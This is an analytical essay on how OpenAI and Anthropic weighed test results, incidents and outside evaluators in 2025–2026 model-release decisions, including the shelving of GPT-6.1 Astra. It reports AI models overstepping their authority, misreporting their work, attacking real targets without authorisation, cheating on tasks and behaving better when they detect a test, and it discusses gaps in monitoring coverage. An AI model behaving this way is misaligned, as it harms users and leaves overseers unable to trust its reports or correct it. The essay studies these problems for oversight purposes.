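OpenAI had run its usual automated tests of skill and behaviour. It had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people who kept the old version. Both sets of results looked good. Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI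 had to weigh the good test results against a vague complaint from staff, and decided to launch the update.

Complaints came within days. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then began restoring the previous version on April 28.

The user comparison was incomplete, and it probably also favoured sycophancy, because people often like flattery. OpenAI thinks its training encouraged the same fault, because it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

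Some invented figures illustrate how informative the testers' complaint could have been. Suppose 10% of updates are sycophantic, and that 90% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the others win the user comparison. An update that wins then has a 14% chance of being sycophantic, up from 10%. Suppose also that testers say something feels off about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the others. If they say this about an update that won, the chance that it is sycophantic rises to 45%. With these figures, the complaint is much better evidence about sycophancy than the comparison, even though it had no number attached.

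OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if users liked the model and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It didn't say how many testers would have to object, so whoever runs the review still has a lot of discretion.

### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold Anthropic couldn't rule out

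Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. In one test, people tried to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, and 63% for those who also had Opus 4.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its capability threshold, though it had ruled this out for every previous model. Anthropic therefore added classifiers that block dangerous answers about weapons and tightened security against theft of the model, without concluding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary protections, so the difference in test results seems to have affected the decision.

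The safeguards didn't visibly delay the launch, because Anthropic had time to prepare. When it released its previous model in February, it warned that the next one might well need them.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, evaluated an early version of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it even inside the company. Anthropic had found similar problems, said further training had largely fixed them, and released the finished model. The test result probably changed the model but not the launch. Because Anthropic never released the version Apollo objected to, outsiders can't tell what the company would have done if the problems had persisted.

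### Releasing GPT-6 Astra with restrictions

When OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, it released the model with restrictions. Only a small group of testers got access to its most powerful hacking functions, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use that involves tools, which took significant computing power. A limited set of organisations got access first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). That left the first group little time to find problems.

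OpenAI also argued that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour. In a computer-use test, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objected that counts from everyday tasks can't support broad claims about alignment. A model that behaves well in routine work may still misbehave in the rare case where breaking a rule would help it finish.

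The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for cases like that before the release, using simulations with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. In a software supply chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. Astra completed such an attack without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes attacked even when its instructions prohibited any target not on a list.

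OpenAI's honeypot test gave the opposite ranking, since Astra attacked none of the bait targets. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Sol's rate at 48%, but OpenAI had reported 56% two days earlier on what seems to be the same test. Because the test imitates the Hugging Face break-in, Astra may have learned to behave well in that situation without becoming more restrained in general. The institute's test also has a weakness, because Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Robert Kirk, who leads this work at the institute, still found the behaviour concerning because Astra also attacked targets it had described as real.

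OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a section on the institute's alignment tests, so the company had at least some of this evidence when it released the model. The institute published its report on September 28, the day OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release Astra's successor.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI built the model to do long, complicated jobs with little human help. In testing, the company found that the model had got worse in two ways.

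GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely to exceed its authority. According to Mint, it sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also worse at telling users what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. These faults are more dangerous together, because a user who gets a false report may never find out that the model overstepped.

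The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness (giving up or stopping short when a task gets difficult). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope.

These goals conflict. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, an agent meets an obstacle in each one. In 80 tasks there is a legitimate way round it, but the other 20 can be finished only by doing something the user hasn't authorised. An agent that always stops never oversteps but abandons 80 tasks it could have finished legitimately, while one that always pushes on finishes those 80 and oversteps in the other 20. Training that rewards finished work will favour the second agent unless it also penalises overstepping. Because a developer can easily improve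 either score by making the other worse, a result for scope is hard to interpret without the matching result for laziness.

Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", and that OpenAI sets an extremely high bar for models it ships to users. "Didn't quite" suggests a near miss, but outsiders can't check that because the statement gave no scores and didn't define the bar. It also didn't say whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended the decision. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that development should be safe inside the company too, but the statement didn't say whether employees would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. That could be risky if an agent that oversteps had access to the company's own code.

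The standard used in the GPT-6.1 Astra decision is closer to OpenAI's promise, made after the 2025 GPT-4o update, to let deception block a launch. The statement on Astra didn't mention that promise, but the decision is consistent with it. The standard can't have been one of the Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds, because those cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement.

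On October 26, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same series. The addendum has sections on whether Terra respects warnings, attacks honeypots and deceives users. OpenAI did not publish a similar account of the shelved Astra, so the most detailed public evidence is about Terra, the model that passed.

### Did GPT-6.2 clear the same bar?

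OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the problems, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned date. The delay was a real loss in a competitive market, but a much smaller one than "scrapped" suggests.

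According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. So it was still worse than GPT-6 Astra at communicating honestly about its work, a problem that had helped stop GPT-6.1.

OpenAI may have had a good reason to release the new model anyway. Leaving out an obstacle may have been less serious than what GPT-6.1 did, or less frequent. But the company also had commercial reasons to accept a lower standard. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't tell whether the new model was an improvement or OpenAI had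 lowered its standard.

There is some evidence that OpenAI changed the balance between persistence and scope. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide for developers says the model may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The guide also advises developers to spell out which decisions need the user's input, so part of the problem is left to developers.

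OpenAI found in testing that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller version had become easier to jailbreak, so before release it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

### Should a company make this decision alone?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but shouldn't have been the one to decide. A company that holds back a model risks losing customers, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI resists that pressure, companies further behind have more to gain by launching a doubtful model. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI is open, because it took weeks to tell Australian officials about an incident involving their systems. OpenAI apologised for its handling of that incident the same day it confirmed it had shelved the model. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

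David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, argues that companies should manage the risks themselves, CBS News reported. The companies certainly know more than a regulator would. OpenAI's staff built the tests and could compare GPT-6.1 with earlier versions, and a regulator would have depended heavily on their work. That is a reason to give a regulator access to the tests, but a weak reason to leave the whole decision to the company.

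A regulator that could only block releases wouldn't have changed what happened to GPT-6.1, since OpenAI blocked it itself. It would have mattered more for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released even though a government institute had found it more prone to unauthorised attacks than Sol. So Astra's launch in September supports Jackson's proposal more than GPT-6.1's cancellation does.

Controlling releases would also do little about models still inside the company, and the summer's break-ins happened during testing and training. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Outsiders would then judge a model much earlier, when the evidence about it is weakest and a delay holds up more of the company's work.

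### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI's largest interruptions in 2026 came after accidents rather than scheduled tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused for two weeks and used the time to harden its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. While its largest planned run was on hold, it gathered evidence about its models' behaviour from smaller runs. After the September 20 breach, it paused for 11 days, then resumed training its frontier models without live internet access.

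An incident is harder to dispute than a test score, because nobody has to ask whether the testers tried hard enough or whether the model would do the same thing in the real world. The victims may also know about it, so a company can't count on keeping its inaction quiet. Once training has stopped, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restart it. These factors probably help explain why the pauses covered many models at once, while the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra stopped only one.

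The drawback is that an incident has to happen first. On September 20 the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, Mint reported. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家, but the control can't shorten the time people take to decide to use it.

Tests and incidents aren't always easy to separate. The honeypot test that OpenAI later used to argue for releasing Astra came from the Hugging Face break-in. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came eight days after the September breach and three days after OpenAI disclosed it. The breach involved a different model, but OpenAI was under intense scrutiny. With less scrutiny, the same scores might not have stopped a launch.

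### What companies choose to disclose

How each decision became public affects how much outsiders can learn from it.

| Decision | Main reason | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Launch GPT-4o on schedule, May 2024 | A fixed date and hurried tests | Employees spoke to reporters |
| Launch and then withdraw a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good user comparisons, then complaints | Users noticed and OpenAI explained |
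| Add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests that couldn't rule out a threshold | Anthropic announced it |
| Restrict GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Capability tests and expert attacks | OpenAI announced it |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests of behaviour | A newspaper reported it and OpenAI confirmed it |
| Pause training, summer and autumn 2026 | Break-ins by AI agents | OpenAI announced it |

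According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The company might have announced it anyway, since it had a developer conference the next day and people would have asked about a new model. Two months later, in November, OpenAI cited the decision and the training pauses as examples of how it paces its work.

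Some people suspected that OpenAI had cancelled the launch to make its technology sound impressive. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are sincere, but he also sees commercial interests behind what the companies say. A company can have both safety and commercial motives, and OpenAI cancelled the launch whichever it had.

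A bigger problem is that outsiders don't know how many other results there were. Suppose one developer gets ten worrying results, acts on eight and publicises two of those. Another gets ten, acts on two and publicises both. Their public records look the same, although the first developer acted four times as often. Some unpublicised cases would make companies look better. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said in November that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, but had announced neither as a general policy.

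General claims about past sacrifices, such as Amodei's on behalf of Anthropic, don't show whether test results changed a decision. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term harm to itself, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has no choice. To tell these cases apart, a reader would need to know what the company had planned before it saw the results. GPT-6.1 Astra is informative because OpenAI had planned an October launch and gave it up.

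The highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model OpenAI had released. If the comparisons also included GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, readers could see how far that model fell short and whether GPT-6.2 did any better.

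## What happens when a test can no longer settle the question?

OpenAI's tests still showed differences between successive models, so the company knew that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse in some ways. Capability tests stop showing such differences as models improve. Once every new model passes a test, the test is saturated, and the developer needs another way to decide whether a model is over a capability threshold.

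Many capability tests can only rule danger out. A model that fails tasks much easier than a dangerous one probably can't do the dangerous one, but a model that passes them could still be unable to do it. Suppose 95% of models over the danger threshold pass a test and 10% of models under it do. Failing then cuts a model's odds of being over the threshold by a factor of 18 (0.90/0.05). Suppose that a few generations later, 90% of models under the threshold pass as well. A pass now multiplies the odds by only 1.06 (0.95/0.90). An analyst who started with a 10% probability that the model is over the threshold should end at 10.5%, and someone still has to make the decision with little help from the test.

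### Sixteen people and a score of 0.613

This has happened most visibly with automated AI research. Anthropic worries that models able to do its researchers' work could speed up AI progress so much that many other risks would grow with it. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, wasn't close to automating research in AI, the field the company knew best and used as an early indicator for others.

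The company's tests gave this claim limited support. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal machine-learning set. Another set included scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Its designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule this out, though it didn't show that the model could replace a researcher. The model did solve fewer than half of 45 hard problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but fixing software is only part of a researcher's job.

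Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, including some who maintain infrastructure. It asked them whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent). Anthropic reported that none thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much more productive the model made them ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

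### What METR found in the survey

METR examined the argument at Anthropic's invitation, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in the survey.

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. In the earlier worked example, adding safeguards made sense whenever the chance of danger was above 3.3%, so an answer of "below 50%" would have been compatible with adding them or not.

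The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs on whether the model needed the next level of protections, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also thought the sample was small. Even 16 unanimous answers from a random sample would be consistent with about 17% of the staff disagreeing, by the calculation used earlier for 50 failed attempts. Because of its own trials of AI coding tools, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

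Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't ask the other 11 whether they had misread the question in the opposite direction. Checking answers in only one direction can bias a survey even if every conversation is honest. METR considered this a minor fault and saw no sign of strong pressure, although it had only summaries of the conversations.

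One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short, because the original response was "clearly answering something different". METR objected that the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. One answer out of 16 doesn't change the result much, but "none" had made the staff sound unanimous.

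METR also found gaps in Anthropic's argument, which a better survey wouldn't have closed. Anthropic hadn't explained why AI research would be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology. It had also treated full automation as the point where the danger starts. But if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without fully replacing any researcher.

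METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) explained that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, months after the model's release, no one had publicly reported that it had automated any important field of research.

The second part of that evidence, months of uneventful public use, didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. No company can have that kind of evidence when it first decides whether to release a model. By the time METR published its review on May 8, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

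METR published two versions of the review. One covered the report as Anthropic had written it, and the other allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The corrections would disclose the missing answer and say that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements in scaffolding. They affected the description of the survey but not the rating. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms of the pilot, but it let METR publish without redactions.

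### What had changed by August

Mythos Preview beat top human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated research suite, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card. The suite was saturated in the sense that analysts had no higher mark to compare the results with. Scores could still rise a long way, as they did on a task that involves making code run faster, where Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't replace its researchers, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

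In August, Anthropic published its second risk report, which ran to 186 pages. It rated three of the four risks higher than it had in February:

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
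| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Some readers count only two increases, perhaps because the February report also called the risk from automated research "low" in places.

The other two increases came more from incidents than from capability tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with the models' usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately provided. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because of these actions, though it maintained that its formal argument probably still supported "very low".

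For known weapons, Anthropic discovered that its biological classifiers had been off for contractors' conversations for almost a year, across about 133 million exchanges. Its review found no clearly concerning misuse, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company admitting that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist. Anthropic also corrected its February rating.

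Test saturation mattered most for automated research. Anthropic said its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't plan to release it.

To replace the saturated tests, Anthropic introduced CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

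Scores on CoBench can still rise, but Anthropic chose the 85% mark by judgement, as it had the earlier mark of 0.6. CoBench results also conflict with other measures. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. And Mythos 5 did worse on CoBench than its predecessor, even though the filter had removed problems that its predecessor found easy. Small differences on CoBench therefore probably don't mean much.

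The August report also addressed some of METR's earlier objections. Anthropic looked for acceleration in fields such as robotics, energy and biotechnology, though its estimate for robotics, a 10% speedup, came from one interview. Its engineers had become less reassuring, and a substantial number said models might be able to replace junior employees within months. By then Anthropic was asking whether a model could replace its whole research staff, including senior people. That is a much higher bar than the entry-level job in February's survey, so Anthropic could give the same answer, "not yet", even if its models had become far more capable.

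METR (2026) also reviewed this risk report, publishing its review of the misalignment section on October 20 and of the automated research section on November 5. The second review came almost three months after the report, which covered events only up to July 15. That was too late to affect most decisions about the models in the report.

Both risk reports express their conclusions mainly in words, without defining how likely "low" or "very low" is, so a decision owner can't use those terms in an expected-loss calculation. The August report does give some figures, but they vary widely. Its figures for the chance of a catastrophe from new biological weapons range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade, a 400-fold difference.

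### Has progress doubled?

A model can also cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research without replacing anyone, if the pace of AI progress has doubled for a sustained period and automation is a plausible cause. One of METR's concerns was that this acceleration could appear well before full automation. According to Webull, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast.

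The report called the doubling a potential early warning. Anthropic is worried about a much more extreme acceleration, in which AI research speeds itself up until one year brings the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to ten-billion-fold increase in computing power. That gap makes a doubling a reasonable threshold for a warning, but it also gives the company a ready argument for continuing once the threshold is reached.

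Measuring whether progress has doubled takes time. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year and each model's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two models' scores then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, and a 95% margin of about 4.2. If progress has doubled, two models released six months apart will differ by 10 points, give or take 4.2. Dividing by the normal gain of 5 points gives an estimated speedup between 1.2 and 2.8. After a full year the range narrows to between 1.6 and 2.4, but by then the company has made two years' worth of progress at the normal rate.

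The real problem is worse because analysts also have to choose an index, a normal period for comparison, and which unreleased models to include. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that even with much better access, METR later put the speedup at about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That range includes the threshold, so someone has to decide whether to act as though the speedup is above or below it.

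The cause is also hard to establish. Anthropic agreed that Mythos Preview was above the previous trend, but attributed the jump to advances by human researchers. Testing that explanation would require knowing how fast the same people would have worked without AI, and no company does the same research both with and without it.

Staff estimates of productivity don't solve this. The median respondent in February already claimed to be twice as productive, yet Anthropic's best estimate was that its models were improving at a steady rate. Both could be true, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

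In September, Anthropic published another measure, an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models did the rating. A model may rate work that resembles its own too highly, and if the company changes the rating model, the index can change even if the research doesn't. People could check a random sample of the ratings, including old ones, to detect both problems.

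Even a perfectly rated share of work doesn't determine how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, a speedup of 1.35. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace this way. But people can also use the time they save to run more experiments or choose better ones, so a 26% share neither confirms nor rules out a doubling.

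### One model, three time horizons

A test with plenty of room for higher scores can still fail to settle the question if the result depends on how analysts score it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

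An invented example shows how this can happen. In 100 runs on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 out of 70) if analysts leave out the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are therefore within the model's reach on every count but the first. If the success rate falls by ten percentage points each time the tasks double in length, the 30-point gap between the first and last counts changes the time horizon by three doublings, or a factor of eight. Sol's highest time horizon figure was more than 24 times its lowest.

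Each convention suits a different question. Someone who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure. Excluding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on hard tasks. Counting cheating as success makes sense if the cheating itself demonstrates the dangerous ability, such as breaking out of the test environment. With a threshold at 50 hours, a developer's choice of convention could put Sol on either side, so the developer should choose before seeing the results and also publish the results under the other conventions.

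### When the model knows it is a test

In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system detecting that it is in an evaluation. Evaluation awareness makes reassuring results weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may not behave well otherwise.

Suppose a test catches 90% of misaligned models when they don't recognise it, and that good models always pass. A pass then cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of ten, so an analyst who thought the model had a 20% chance of being misaligned should lower that to 2.4%. Now suppose misaligned models recognise the test 80% of the time and always behave well when they do. They pass 82% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), so the analyst should only lower the estimate to about 17%. More runs won't help if the model recognises the test every time.

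Anthropic deliberately produced an example of this by training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means and giving it impossible coding tasks. The model cheated significantly less when Anthropic described the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often explained in its written reasoning that the test called for not cheating. The version without this training behaved almost the same either way. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, because an ordinary model may have no such goal.

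Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. thezvi thinks it matters much more when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case the tests are meant to catch. That reasoning seems right, since a harmless model has little to hide, but it doesn't make dangerous misalignment any more likely.

### What developers can use instead

The most obvious response is to build a harder test. This lets analysts compare models' scores, but building the test takes experts' time, and it may not stay useful for long. Model 2 scored eight points higher than Mythos Preview on CoBench, and about three more gains of that size would reach the 85% mark. Tests based on a company's own past problems are also hard for outsiders to check, because they are realistic partly by being private.

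Staff surveys are quick and inexpensive, and the respondents see how a model performs on real work. But employees are judging their own company's product, often after little time with it. METR suggested letting them give any percentage, or at least adding an option below 1%, along with neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long each person had used the model. These changes would cost almost nothing and would make the survey more useful for a decision, since average answers of 2% and 30% call for different actions.

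Data from actual use avoids the artificiality of tests. METR also recommended tracking how efficiently new methods use computing power and how much a company spends on different parts of its research, which might reveal acceleration earlier than public events would. But incidents are evidence only if someone notices them. Anthropic's monitor checks only 0.2% of some internal traffic that involves tools. If an agent does something alarming in 50 requests on such a channel, the monitor has about a 10% chance of checking at least one of them. In one case, unmonitored agents were running on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and staff found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Checking more traffic takes computing power and staff time, and when the August report was written, staff were reading about 50 cases a week.

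A safety case combines all these kinds of evidence in one argument. The August report does this for misalignment, with claims about what the models can hide, what the monitors would catch and eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. This lets critics attack a particular step. For example, thezvi objected that ruling out eight pathways doesn't rule out others, and noted that several claims would fail together if the models were better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic believes. A safety case takes experts months to write, and few people will read all of it. It may also fail to settle the question, as when Anthropic chose a higher rating than its own argument supported.

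Finally, a developer can treat the threshold as crossed because it can't show otherwise, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer safeguards and avoids treating a saturated test as informative. This approach is practical when the safeguards are ready, as they were for Opus 4, though some users will lose access to harmless help.

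The protections Anthropic plans to have by the time its models reach the automated research threshold aren't ready. They include unusually ambitious security projects and complete logs of its important development work, with AI checking the logs for problems. In August, Anthropic reported only some progress towards them. If it treated the threshold as crossed before finishing this work, it would have to hold back its most useful internal models until the work was done, or keep using those models while admitting that its protections fell short of its own plan.

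## Can outside evaluators inside a company stay independent?

METR's review of automated research appeared almost three months after Anthropic's August risk report, too late for most of the decisions the report covered. Evaluators who work inside a company can examine the evidence while its leaders are still deciding. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, on very different terms.

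These embedded evaluators rely on the company for desks, computers and most of their evidence. The company can therefore influence a report without editing it, by narrowing the question, withholding records or deciding which employees the evaluators meet.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which cites Anthropic's announcement.

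METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR can then tell readers that it removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

METR has worked under much tighter terms. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Nothing suggests that they removed an unwelcome finding, but readers had no way to check.

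Anthropic places tighter restrictions on evaluators with less access. SecureBio and others at the lowest of three levels carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. The top level adds access similar to an employee's, and in October METR was the only evaluator that had it.

METR may see only part of how Anthropic makes decisions about its models. When Anthropic described the role in September, it said embedded evaluators could "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed" and check whether the company keeps its commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That would cover much of what outsiders can't see today, such as whether leaders overruled their advisers. But METR has the same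 access as the risk teams, who prepare the advice, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. METR may therefore see the advice and the outcome without hearing the discussion in between. The exception for privileged information could also limit what METR sees, because executives often consult lawyers before a risky launch.

### Who pays the evaluators?

METR planned to pay for its work at Anthropic itself. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

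An evaluator can depend on a developer for more than money. METR needs the company to invite it back, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms even when it is free to publish. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve it, but METR would need their cooperation again for another report of that kind.

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Accenture, a large consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

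On September 18, the day Anthropic announced this partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on conflicts of interest. They wanted embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they said, no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it in a way that depends on what it finds.

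Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. In December 2025, it announced that it would form a joint business group with Anthropic and train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Tens of thousands of its developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment. A harsh safety finding about Claude could hurt a product that Accenture recommends to its clients.

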